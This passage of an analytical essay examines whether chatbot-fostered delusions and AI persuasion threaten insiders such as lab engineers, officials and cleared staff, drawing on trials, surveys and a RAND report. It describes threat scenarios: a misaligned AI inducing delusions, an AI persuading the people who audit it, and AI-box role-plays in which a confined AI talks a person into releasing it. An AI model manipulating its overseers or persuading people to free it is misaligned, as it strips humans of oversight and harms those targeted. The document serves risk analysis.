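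For security purposes, ordinary error may matter more than delusion anyway. An official doesn't have to be deluded to approve the wrong strike, and an engineer can remove a safeguard because of a single false claim about how well a model performed in testing. The arithmetic of many steps then works against the expert. Suppose a chatbot gives an official 50 pieces of wrong advice in a year, and the official catches each one with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is

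1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent.

Even an official who caught 99 percent of them would have about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one.

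## How insiders' working conditions change the risk

An official who catches nearly all of a chatbot's errors when rested may catch far fewer after two nights without sleep. Jobs affect how long people talk to chatbots, what they talk about, how well they sleep, and whether anyone around them disagrees. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions in ordinary users or psychiatric patients, so applying their results to insiders nearly always means arguing by analogy.

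### Hours of use

The best-known study of how the amount of chatbot use affects people is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose.

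Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants decided for themselves how far to exceed the five minutes, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier as a result of the breakup.

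The randomized comparisons gave small, mixed results. People who used voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own. The researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assignments had changed, so even these comparisons are not a clean test. The trial also had no group without a chatbot and did not measure delusions.

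Trial participants used the chatbot far less than people in the reported cases did. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Anthony Tan spent one or two hours a day on his conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* classes 42 of its 185 reports as intensive use, meaning use for most of the person's waking hours, or repeated sessions that ran overnight or lasted at least eight hours. The trial can't show the effects of use that heavy.

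A later trial came closer to the content of the delusions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them. The dose in this trial was the model's warmth, while the hours of use stayed much the same.

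The warmer versions made AI seem 11 points more conscious to participants, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones did. They also moved participants about 5 points toward believing that AI really is conscious. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the version they got made no significant difference to that belief a month later. The contrast suggests the shift takes repeated exposure, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

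Belief in AI consciousness was also the most common theme in the Human Line Project's reports, appearing in 47 of the 102 with clear delusions. But a 5-point shift in opinion is far from a delusion, and most of Kirk and colleagues' participants continued to think AI is not conscious. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on mental health, and attachment was highest with moderately warm versions. Employees who spend the same number of hours with different models may therefore face different risks.

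### What people use the hours for

Surveys suggest that personal use of AI is more closely linked to poor mental health than work use is. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Daily users had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. When the researchers separated use by purpose, only personal use was significantly linked to depressive symptoms. Buck and Maheux found a similar pattern for psychosis risk, which correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (*r* = 0.33) than for automating tasks (*r* = 0.15).

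*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, is a partial exception. It linked using AI for programming to slightly more depressive symptoms. The link was very weak, about the same strength as the one for using AI for companionship.

Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, which could explain the results of all these surveys. Following people over time only helps a little in ruling this out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less human contact and lower well-being, but only 439 people answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use the service themselves.

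Long hours may also result from the spiral. In the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, every user's chatbot professed romantic love or strong friendship, and the researchers suspect that such tactics encourage excessive use. Watching for a sudden rise in hours as a warning sign might therefore help an employer more than limiting hours as a precaution.

### Lost sleep

Sleep loss can bring on psychotic symptoms in people with no history of them. *The role of sleep dysfunction in the occurrence of delusions and hallucinations* describes small experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which healthy people began to hallucinate, more often and more severely the longer they stayed awake. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) had to rely on historical studies because researchers now consider it unethical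 to keep people awake for more than 48 hours.

Mania may be more relevant, since more than half of the Human Line Project's clear delusions were grandiose. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a research review, reports that across 17 studies a median of 77 percent of patients had disturbed sleep before a manic episode. But a reduced need for sleep is itself a symptom of mania, so the disturbed sleep may be the start of the illness. Lost sleep may also bring on mania, which then cuts sleep further.

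A treatment for bipolar depression provides evidence that sleep loss can cause mania. Doctors sometimes keep patients awake on purpose because this can quickly lift their mood. *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* reports that 5 to 10 percent of these patients then switch to mania or a milder form of it, similar to the rate with antidepressants. These patients already had bipolar disorder, so the risk for most insiders must be much lower.

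Some previously healthy people have also become manic after losing sleep. *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?* mentions such cases, including patients who recovered soon after sleeping normally again. Case reports show that this can happen but not how often. Much of the other evidence is patients' recollections, as *Trauma, Hyperarousal, and Sleep* cautions. The most-cited study that followed patients forward in time found that lost sleep predicted depressive symptoms over six months but not mania.

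For people with bipolar disorder, irregular sleep predicts relapse better than average hours of sleep. If the same holds for first episodes, a minister who flies between time zones or an officer on rotating shifts could be at more risk than someone who reliably sleeps six hours. So could the developers Jeff Clark described, who skip sleep to run more AI agents.

Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night, but *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that a chatbot's constant availability could also disturb sleep. Ms. A, who was 36 hours short of sleep when she started using GPT-4o, may have experienced both. The 15.7 percent of the Human Line Project's reports that mention sleep loss is probably an undercount, since the form for relatives had no question about it.

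### Conditions in each group

None of these studies measured delusions among insiders. The table gives the likely effect of each working condition and the kind of evidence for it.

| Condition | Group | Likely effect on risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours on code that runs or fails | Lab engineers | Lower than for the same hours of personal conversation | Analogy with consumer chats about software |
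| Unreleased versions with less safety training | Lab engineers | Uncertain, perhaps higher | Analogy with differences between public models |
| Asking AI instead of colleagues | Lab engineers | Higher | Direct that it happens, by analogy for the effect |
| Few people who contradict them | Senior leaders | Higher | Opinion and simulations |
| Secrecy about work | Cleared staff | Higher | Analogy with isolated chatbot users |
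| Colleagues who must report odd behavior | Cleared staff | Shorter episodes | Analogy with cases that did not involve chatbots |
| Lost or irregular sleep | All | Higher | Direct for mania and psychosis, by analogy for chatbot-fostered delusions |

### Lab engineers

Lab staff use AI far more than most people. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August, who said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A Fortune (2026) headline from that January gave the figure as 100 percent for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

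Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio doesn't measure conversation, since an engineer who has six agents fixing bugs is not having long conversations with them about consciousness. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

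However, that backlog weakens the safeguard of quick feedback. In the 2025 survey, engineers preferred to give Claude tasks whose results they could easily check, and more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Claude now also helps run experiments and automates evaluations and safety audits. Bad code often crashes, but a mistaken safety audit may look just like a correct one, so quick feedback gives engineers less protection in some of the work that matters most for security.

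Most engineers probably don't use AI only for code either. Of the 2,152 daily users in Perlis and colleagues' survey, 1,033 used AI for work and only 277 did not use it for personal purposes. So at least 756 of the 1,033, or 73 percent, used it for both. A few personal conversations can matter as much as many technical ones. Suppose an engineer has 100 conversations a week about software and 10 about relationships. At rates in line with those Sharma and colleagues found, 0.5 percent of the software conversations and 8 percent of the relationship conversations would have the potential to distort beliefs or decisions. That is an expected 0.5 software conversations and 0.8 relationship conversations a week.

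Engineers may also talk to unreleased versions that have had less safety training. Public models differed widely in how often they endorsed delusions in the replayed conversations described earlier, so differences in training could matter a great deal. But less training does not always mean more danger, because sycophancy comes partly from training on people's ratings, and a version from before that stage might flatter less. Engineers who test an unfinished model also expect it to misbehave, which may make them more careful.

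Work at the labs has become more solitary in some ways. Anthropic's staff said they now turn first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one regretted that junior people came with questions less often. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for two of the company's main products, had found that working with agents made people's jobs lonelier, and that the company had responded with team activities.

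On the other hand, Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* that Anthropic's employees now spend more time in meetings. More of them may also be past the peak ages for a first psychotic episode. Meetings give colleagues a chance to notice that someone looks exhausted or talks strangely, but only if they know what is normal for that person. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, so at least four-fifths of its staff had been there less than two years.

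### Senior leaders

*AI Psychosis Is Real, Rare and Rising*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur, argues that company founders are especially exposed because they work in isolation, succeed by believing things others don't, and employ people reluctant to challenge them. The article has no data on founders, but its argument fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which the user hears only from the chatbot.

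Ten advisers who would agree with the boss whether the boss was right or wrong are no better than none, because their agreement provides no information. They are worse than none if the boss counts them as ten independent opinions. Leaders may also choose misleading tools because they enjoy them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' judgment received a thumbs-up from users more often than average.

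Elected leaders hear plenty of criticism from opponents and journalists, which should put them at lower risk than founders. But they can easily dismiss it as hostile, and critics can only challenge beliefs they know about. Geoff Lewis's peers, for example, expressed concern because he had posted his claims in public.

Figures on AI use are harder to find for officials than for lab staff. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that members of the UK House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, about 19 percent of people with graduate degrees and 18 percent of those with household incomes of at least $100,000 used AI daily, compared with 10 percent overall. Many senior officials belong to both groups, so they may well be frequent users. But often an aide will have the conversation and the official will see only the result. The aide might catch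 the chatbot's errors, but might also be misled by them.

### Cleared staff

An analyst who starts to suspect a colleague of spying can't test the idea on a spouse or an old friend if the reasons are classified. Secrecy cuts the analyst off from some of the people most likely to say the idea sounds wrong. It also limits what the analyst can lawfully tell a public chatbot, so the chatbot has less to elaborate on. The analyst could still describe the situation vaguely and get a flattering answer.

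The evidence that isolation raises the risk is weak. Social isolation appears in 57 percent of the Human Line Project's reports, but mostly as a consequence of chatbot use, and the form for relatives asked about it directly. Cleared staff also have cleared colleagues with whom they can discuss at least part of their work.

Those colleagues must report worrying behavior, and their reports could catch a delusion that continuous vetting would miss. In the case Loughran decided, a coworker's report started the investigation, but another colleague had taken similar talk for diligence, and nobody at Bangor reported the young Marine.

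Reporting also does more to shorten episodes than to prevent them. The average number of affected employees at any one time is the number of new cases per year multiplied by how long each lasts. Symptoms lasted a median of four months in the Human Line Project's reports. For an organization with 5,000 staff and Alexander's loose rate of 1 in 8,000 a year, that gives

5,000 × (1/8,000) × (4/12) ≈ 0.21.

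The organization would have an affected employee about a fifth of the time. If it suspended access after one month because of colleagues' reports, that would fall to about a twentieth of the time. Both numbers are rough. The first is based on the median duration, which doesn't reflect the long tail of cases that lasted nine months or more, and the second depends on somebody noticing every case.

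## Whether accidental delusions tell us about deliberate persuasion

In the cases described so far, chatbots strengthened false beliefs without anyone directing them to, which is incidental reinforcement. Targeted persuasion is a deliberate attempt, by a person or an AI system, to change what a chosen individual believes or does. A foreign government that wanted an official to cancel an operation would have to attempt targeted persuasion, and the accidental cases may tell us little about whether it would succeed.

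### Many people or many approaches

Accidental cases depend on a large number of users. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at over 900 million, enough for even a very rare reaction to occur repeatedly. Recorded cases are rare. The 28 patients in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the Vanderbilt study, were 0.013 percent of those receiving mental health care there. Millions of people use much the same product, and we hear about the few who proved susceptible. A deliberate persuader starts with one person, who may not be susceptible, and can change only the approach.

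The cases show that text can contribute to an extreme change of belief. Ms. A's hope of reaching her dead brother became a conviction during one night of typing to a chatbot, although lost sleep and perhaps her medication also played a part. In the AI-box role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002, a person playing a confined AI sometimes persuaded another player, by text alone, to release it, but the players kept their conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what happened.

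The cases don't show how a typical person would respond to a determined attempt. Suppose, as an invented example, that any one approach works on 1 person in 8,000. Everyone might have the same 1-in-8,000 chance of succumbing to each new approach. Alternatively, 1 person in 8,000 might succumb to anything and everyone else to nothing. Someone counting accidental cases would see the same number either way, but the difference would matter a great deal to a persuader with a single target:

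| Approaches tried | Chance of success if everyone is equally susceptible | Chance of success if 1 person in 8,000 is susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125% | 0.0125% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.0125% |
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 0.0125% |

Most of the classified cases in Alexander's survey involved a known risk factor, which suggests that susceptibility varies widely between people. But it also changes with sleep, grief and illness, so someone who resists at one point might not resist a few months later.

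A persuader also can't go on trying forever, because targets may notice. Suppose that each approach succeeds with probability *s*, that the target reports a failed one with probability *d*, and that a report ends the campaign. The chance of ever succeeding is then

*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

With *s* at 1 in 8,000 and *d* at 5 percent, the persuader's overall chance of success is about 1 in 400, even if everyone is equally susceptible and the persuader never runs out of ideas. That is twenty times the chance from a single attempt, but still low. Colleagues and security staff who take reports seriously would therefore protect better against deliberate attempts than against accidental delusions, which people rarely report in themselves.

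### Whether having an aim helps

Yudkowsky and Soares make a cautious version of the argument that if chatbots do this much damage without anyone intending it, they could do far more if someone did intend it.

The trouble with the argument is that a chatbot may be effective partly because it has no aim. *Folie à Machine* argues that a chatbot, unlike a cult leader or a scammer, has no agenda of its own and so feeds whatever delusion a person is most prone to. A persuader who needs an official to believe one particular thing has to steer the conversation and eventually contradict the official. The fully sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations would have failed such a persuader about half the time, because it strengthened whichever belief the user leaned toward.

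A reader of the essay raised the possibility of a system that optimizes for what a person is most susceptible to. None of the reported cases appears to involve one, so we can't learn from them how well such a system would work.

Chatbots sometimes accidentally foster a belief that somebody would want others to hold. Nearly half of the clear delusions in the Human Line Project's reports concerned AI consciousness. If the same share applied to Alexander's loose rate, about 1 person in 17,000 would form such a delusion each year, and a lab with 5,000 employees would have about a 25 percent chance of at least one case in a year. Most people with such a delusion would never do anything drastic about it. But someone who wanted a lab employee to see a model as a prisoner might not need to persuade anybody. The accidental rate must be close to zero for a belief about a particular general or safety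 test.

### The large persuasion trials

Researchers have also tested deliberate persuasion directly, so we don't have to infer its effects from accidental delusions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that compared AI with the strongest human persuaders. Across its four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

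The first three experiments concerned opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The partner was either a human persuader or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic.

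The AI models moved opinions roughly 13 points further than the control chat did. The table shows the human persuaders' results and the resources the researchers gave them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Top prize | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | £10 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament itself | £1,000 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
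| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | £1,000 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | £1,000 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | £1,000 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.) The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The AI had already beaten them, and it beat them again after they used a coaching tool that let them practice against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. When the researchers estimated an effect for each persuader separately, none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI average.

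Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

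Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05), so an insider who relied on a feeling of being misled would apparently get little warning of false claims.

Earlier trials suggest the same. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarizes experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK had 91,000 conversations with AI. The experiments covered 19 models, 707 political positions and eight rhetorical strategies, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research. The Decoder reports that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and that the most persuasive models were less accurate.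 GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when its instructions emphasized information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

Lin's team ran chatbot trials with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots' persuasive power fell by more than half, according to PsyPost.

The trials look very different from a delusional spiral, in which the chatbot agrees with the user. In the trials, the AI argued for an assigned position, often against the participant's own view, mostly by making a great many claims. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. So a chatbot can contradict people and still persuade them, at least about government policy. That weakens the objection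 that a chatbot trying to persuade someone of a particular view would lose whatever makes chatbots effective. But it also means that persuasion in the trials and delusional spirals probably work by different mechanisms, so strong results in one are not much evidence about the other.

### Average shifts and extreme ones

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved 52 and the rest didn't move. The change among opponents shows that many people crossed the middle of the scale, but someone who starts at 45 can cross it by moving 6 points.

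Delusions are too rare to affect an average like this. If 1 participant in 8,000 moved the full 100 points and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.0125 points. The margin of error on the AI's lead over most groups of humans was about 1.5 points, more than a hundred times as large. A trial with 7,000 people would therefore find about the same average whether or not chatbots occasionally drive someone into a delusion. For the same reason, thousands of delusions among 900 million users would be compatible with chatbots having no effect on the average person.

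Small average shifts can matter more to security than extreme ones. A 13-point shift won't lead an official who strongly opposes an operation to approve it, but it might sway one who is nearly undecided. Difficult decisions are often close, and the people making them usually want more information, which the persuasive models supplied.

The shifts faded considerably over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. Lin's team found that about a third of the shift remained after some weeks. This fading would protect insiders from being permanently swayed by a single conversation, but they could still make a decision under its influence the same afternoon. None of these trials tested what happens when nightly conversations continue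 for months, as they did in many of the delusion cases.

### How far the trials apply to insiders

The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial were ordinary members of an online survey panel, not selected for being isolated, ill or sleepless. The AI outperformed humans by a statistically significant margin in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined. The results are therefore better evidence about people who would pass a background check than the delusion cases are.

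The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). These figures compare AI with humans and don't show how far the better-informed participants moved in total. The participants were also laypeople with varying interest in British politics, so we can infer little from the result about an intelligence analyst arguing about their own field.

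Participants had very little at stake, since they earned about £12 an hour and nothing depended on what they said about policy. In the fourth experiment, they could make a real but tiny sacrifice by donating any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

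Giving up 21 pence risks far less than removing a safeguard or leaking a secret, which could end a person's career or send them to prison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven studies, cautions that the usual measures, such as attitudes and intentions, may differ in how close they are to actual behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on opinions and on actions were not correlated.

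The trials also didn't fully test targeted persuasion, because the AI used the same general strategy on everyone within each experiment, and the participants had agreed to take part. A persuader who studied one official for months might do better. But many officials would never start the conversation, and aides and security systems make it hard for strangers to reach them.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention another gap in their study, that the persuaders and participants were strangers. People may listen more to someone they know and trust, and here the accidental cases do add evidence that some users come to treat a chatbot as a close friend and talk to it for hours a day without being paid. That would greatly help a persuader who had to hold a busy person's attention. It is unclear how many insiders would form such an attachment, and whether they would still trust the chatbot once it began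 trying to persuade them.

### RAND's assessment

In *Manipulating Minds*, the most detailed security study of the subject, Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer (2025) examine for RAND whether someone could use chatbots to cause delusions on purpose, either in a whole population or in specific people.

RAND had limited evidence. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports 49 documented cases, although other summaries give 43, and adds that about half the people had earlier mental health conditions. RAND itself says that most had earlier conditions or delusions, while a minority may have had no previous mental health concerns. Both statements can be right if some people had delusions that were never diagnosed. RAND also warns that estimates of scale depend largely on which symptoms are counted.

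The report considers three scenarios:

- **Epistemic drift.** Chatbots reinforce delusions with nobody intending it, as in the cases known so far.
- **Weaponization.** An adversary uses chatbots to cause or strengthen delusions.
- **A severely misaligned AGI.** An artificial general intelligence, meaning a future system with broadly human-level abilities or better, does so in pursuit of aims of its own.

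RAND concludes that the most plausible results of epistemic drift are limited in scale and not concentrated among people who can affect national security. This is weaker than it may sound, because "not concentrated" means only that insiders don't have more than their share of cases. A large enough group of insiders will probably include a case even if its rate is below average. The conclusion also rests on the same publicly known cases as the other evidence, and an agency that found a deluded officer would be unlikely to announce it.

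For the other two scenarios, RAND considers harm to chosen individuals or defined groups the most concerning of the plausible outcomes, based on both how bad such an attack would be and how likely it is. This judgment isn't based on known victims of deliberate attacks, and none of the cases described here looks like a deliberate attack. RAND's main reason is that an adversary targeting millions of people would have to affect a great many of them to harm a country, while one person in the right job might be enough. Matthew Turner, an emergency physician who discussed the report for HSToday, makes the same point about a single intelligence officer.

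Attacks on whole populations have some basis in fact. Turner describes Swedish researchers who invented a disease and got several chatbots to present it as real, and it later appeared in published medical papers. Outsiders can evidently get a false claim into the answers that everyone receives. But the people who repeated this one had only trusted a wrong answer, and presumably would have dropped it once someone told them the truth.

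RAND also lists several constraints on all three scenarios. Kiplinger mentions that leading AI companies would probably notice a hostile campaign quickly, that many people are not susceptible, and that beliefs are hard to turn into actions. Detection by AI companies is a good defense only for products those companies run. A company can't monitor a copy of a model on someone else's computer, and Kiplinger notes that military and civilian government workers sometimes use AI tools their agencies haven't approved.

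The same defense could fail inside an AI lab, where the AI might target the people who would have to notice the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues list as one danger of persuasive AI that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it. Those people read the model's output all day and can't simply refuse to talk to it.

RAND recommends training in "cognitive resilience" for valuable and high-risk groups without a known history of psychosis. So it doesn't treat the lack of a known history as sufficient protection, even though it thinks most victims so far had some earlier problem. It is doubtful that such training would work, given how little general warnings helped people in the experiments on expertise.

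### What a persuader would gain from a delusion

Even if an adversary could cause delusions in chosen people, delusion would be a poor way to get a specific act done competently. Ms. A, Daniel and Biesma were in no state to carry out a complicated plan for someone else, and their behavior soon attracted attention.

Some delusions end in violence. Turner describes a Connecticut man with a history of alcoholism and suicidality who came to believe that his mother was poisoning him. ChatGPT agreed with him, and in August 2025 he killed her and himself. But no outsider had chosen the belief that led to the killings, and a persuader who wanted him to do something else would have had no obvious way to bring it about.

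An adversary might want only to put someone out of action or damage their judgment. A delusion would be enough for that, and RAND's main concern includes impaired judgment as well as intended harmful behavior. An official who is unwell but still at work is more dangerous than one who is obviously ill, because a deputy can take over from the second. The employee in Loughran's decision stayed in cleared work for months after he first reported odd events.

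In one of RAND's hypothetical examples, as Kiplinger relates it, the target believes that a chatbot is sentient and that people must listen to it. This example avoids the problem of competence. The delusion doesn't have to include the act the adversary wants, because the chatbot can ask for it later, and the target may be quite capable of doing it.

But this example is frightening mostly because of the deference, and people can defer to a chatbot without thinking it is alive, as the doctors in Pakistan did. An adversary who could alter an official's AI tools would probably have more success inserting a few plausible errors than trying to cause a delusion. The official would still sleep, work and behave normally, so colleagues would have nothing odd to report.

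## Studies that could settle the question

We can learn little about insiders from the research so far, partly because hardly any of it recorded people's occupations. Recording them would take little effort, and researchers could start with patients clinics already see.

### Occupation in clinical records

The Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, lists its patients' ages, diagnoses and treatment histories but not their jobs. On its form for relatives, the Human Line Project asks whether the person lost a job but not what the job was. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, only 53 of the 185 reports indicate whether the person had been employed.

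*An Echo Chamber of One* recommends that psychiatrists take a "technological history" from patients with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behavior. Psychiatrists would ask which chatbots the patient used, for how long and at what hours, and whether the conversations influenced any important beliefs or decisions. To make this history useful for studying insiders, they could also ask what job the patient had when the symptoms began and whether it gave access to anything critical. They would need to ask about the job at onset because 31 of the 185 reports mention job loss, and a patient who is unemployed on admission may have been an engineer when the delusion started.

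Researchers could then compare these patients with others of the same age and sex who used chatbots about as much. People in treatment for something unrelated, such as a broken leg, would make a better comparison than Vanderbilt's groups, in which everyone had a psychotic disorder. If screening works, insiders should be rare among all patients with psychosis, whether or not a chatbot played a part, so the groups would look alike and the study could miss the effect. If insiders were much rarer among the delusion cases than among people treated for unrelated conditions, the skeptics would have good evidence that screening or expertise protects. Similar shares of insiders would suggest that neither makes much difference.

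Such a study would need many more cases than anyone has collected. With four comparison patients for each case, and 5 percent of those patients in technical jobs, researchers would need about 640 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that technical workers have half the usual odds of a delusion. They would need about 300 to have the same chance of detecting doubled odds. Vanderbilt found 28 cases in more than three years, and RAND found 49 documented cases in all, according to Kiplinger. Clearance holders are rarer than technical workers, so a study of them would have to be even larger.

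The diagnosis would also have to be consistent. Augustin and colleagues point out that most published cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or follow-up. For 29 percent of the Human Line Project's reports, the clinicians who read them disagreed about whether delusions were present. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests agreeing on a definition through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Those applying the definition should not know the patient's job, since they might see a grand theory as ambition in an engineer but as illness in a mechanic.

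### Health registers linked to jobs and clearances

A government could link medical records to employment records and a list of clearance holders, then compare how often clearance holders and other workers develop a psychotic disorder. Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026* reports that about 3.7 million Americans were eligible for access to secrets at the end of fiscal 2023. At the ordinary rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, about 980 of them would develop a psychotic disorder annually. If screening halved that rate, there would be about 490 cases, with a margin of error of roughly 9 percent. So one year of good records could show fairly precisely how the rate among clearance holders compares with the rate among other workers, after adjusting for age and sex.

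The records would be much less informative about chatbots. Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 would add 37 cases a year to the 980, but chance alone would typically change the yearly total by about 31. His loose rate of 1 in 8,000 would add about 460, which would be obvious if all those people saw a doctor, but many might not. Only 55 of the Human Line Project's 185 reports mention a health professional, although some people may have seen one without mentioning it.

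Researchers could partly avoid this problem by tracking changes over time. If psychosis became more common among the public as chatbots spread, but not among clearance holders, that would suggest screening protects against whatever caused the rise. But clearance holders may also have become more reluctant to seek treatment, or may pay privately to keep it out of the records, and the resulting fall in diagnoses would look like protection.

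The clearance data may also need work. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports significant reliability problems in data used to oversee the clearance process. These problems may not affect the basic list of who holds a clearance, but researchers would have to check.

### Surveys of staff

A confidential survey could find people with delusions who never see a doctor. It should ask respondents about their colleagues as well as themselves, since deluded people seldom report themselves.

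Colleagues may notice less than relatives do, though. Of the 90 second-hand reports, 67 came from parents, siblings, children or partners and 8 from friends. At most 9 could have come from colleagues. This may be because colleagues don't feel entitled to report someone else's breakdown to a support group, or because they never learn of it. A survey could test the second possibility by asking how many colleagues have some other condition that people often keep to themselves, such as diabetes, and comparing the answers with its known frequency. (Alexander's check with identical twins and people named Michael used traits that are harder to hide.)

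Asking about colleagues also adds fewer people than it seems to. If 500 employees of a 5,000-person lab each describe 30 colleagues, the survey collects 15,000 descriptions but covers at most 5,000 people, each described three times on average. Researchers can, however, use the overlap to detect underreporting. If only one of three close colleagues mentions an obvious case, the other two either missed it or kept quiet.

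Careless survey answers can outnumber real cases when the condition is rare. At Alexander's loose rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would have about 0.6 cases a year. If every employee filled in the survey and 1 in 1,000 ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, the survey would produce about five false cases. Researchers would therefore have to follow up each report by asking what the person believed, for how long and what happened next.

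An outside body would have to run the survey and keep the answers from employers. Cleared staff would also need legal protection, because they are supposed to report worrying behavior and could incriminate themselves by describing something they hadn't reported. Without that protection, the survey might find no cases simply because people were afraid to answer.

If lab staff reported affected people at the same rate as Alexander's readers did, that would be strong evidence against the idea that insiders are safer. A much lower rate would support the skeptics, provided there was evidence that the survey could detect cases. The survey should also cover beliefs that people acted on and later dropped, since these can affect security even if they were never delusions.

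### How many people a study needs

Suppose a study finds no cases at all. How low the risk must be depends on the number of person-years, meaning the number of people multiplied by the years of observation. If each person has a yearly risk *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* person-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

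(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A study therefore needs about 24,000 person-years without a case to rule out a rate of 1 in 8,000. If one case occurs, it needs about 38,000 person-years, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. For Anthropic, Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the past twelve months, which implies a little over 5,000 employees. The table assumes a combined staff of 13,000 and shows how long each group would take to accumulate the required person-years if no cases occurred.

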